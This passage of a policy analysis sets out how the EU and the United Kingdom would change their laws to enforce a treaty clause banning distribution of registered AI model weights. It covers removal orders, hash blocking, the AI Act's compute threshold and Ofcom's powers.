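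### What the EU and the United Kingdom would have to change

The EU could adopt a new regulation modeled on the one for terrorist content. It would have to ban the distribution of registered weights, because the Digital Services Act takes its definition of illegal content from other laws. It would also have to give authorities the power to issue removal orders, and set the deadline and fines. The Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts that don't know about a file could stay as it is, since the treaty clause also applies only to hosts that know. A duty to block listed hashes would probably be specific enough to comply with the ban on general monitoring.

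The AI Act would need amending too. It lets developers train models with more than 10^25 operations if they assess and reduce the risks, which would conflict with a treaty that set a limit at or below that figure. EU regulations normally leave criminal offenses to the member states, so the EU would rely mainly on administrative fines. The clause allows this because it requires governments to make distribution unlawful, but not necessarily a crime.

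In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament legislates. Parliament could copy most of section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, but make the test whether the register lists a model rather than what someone made it for. Parliament would also need to drop the offense of simple possession, state that receiving an order gives a host knowledge, and add the deadlines. Scotland and Northern Ireland would need matching offenses.

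Ofcom, which already regulates online platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023, could issue the orders. It can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so Parliament would not need to raise the maximum fine to meet the clause's minimum. Parliament could add the new offense to the Act's list of priority offenses, but it would still need to give Ofcom the power to order the removal of a particular file, because Ofcom mostly supervises platforms' systems and doesn't decide on individual uploads.
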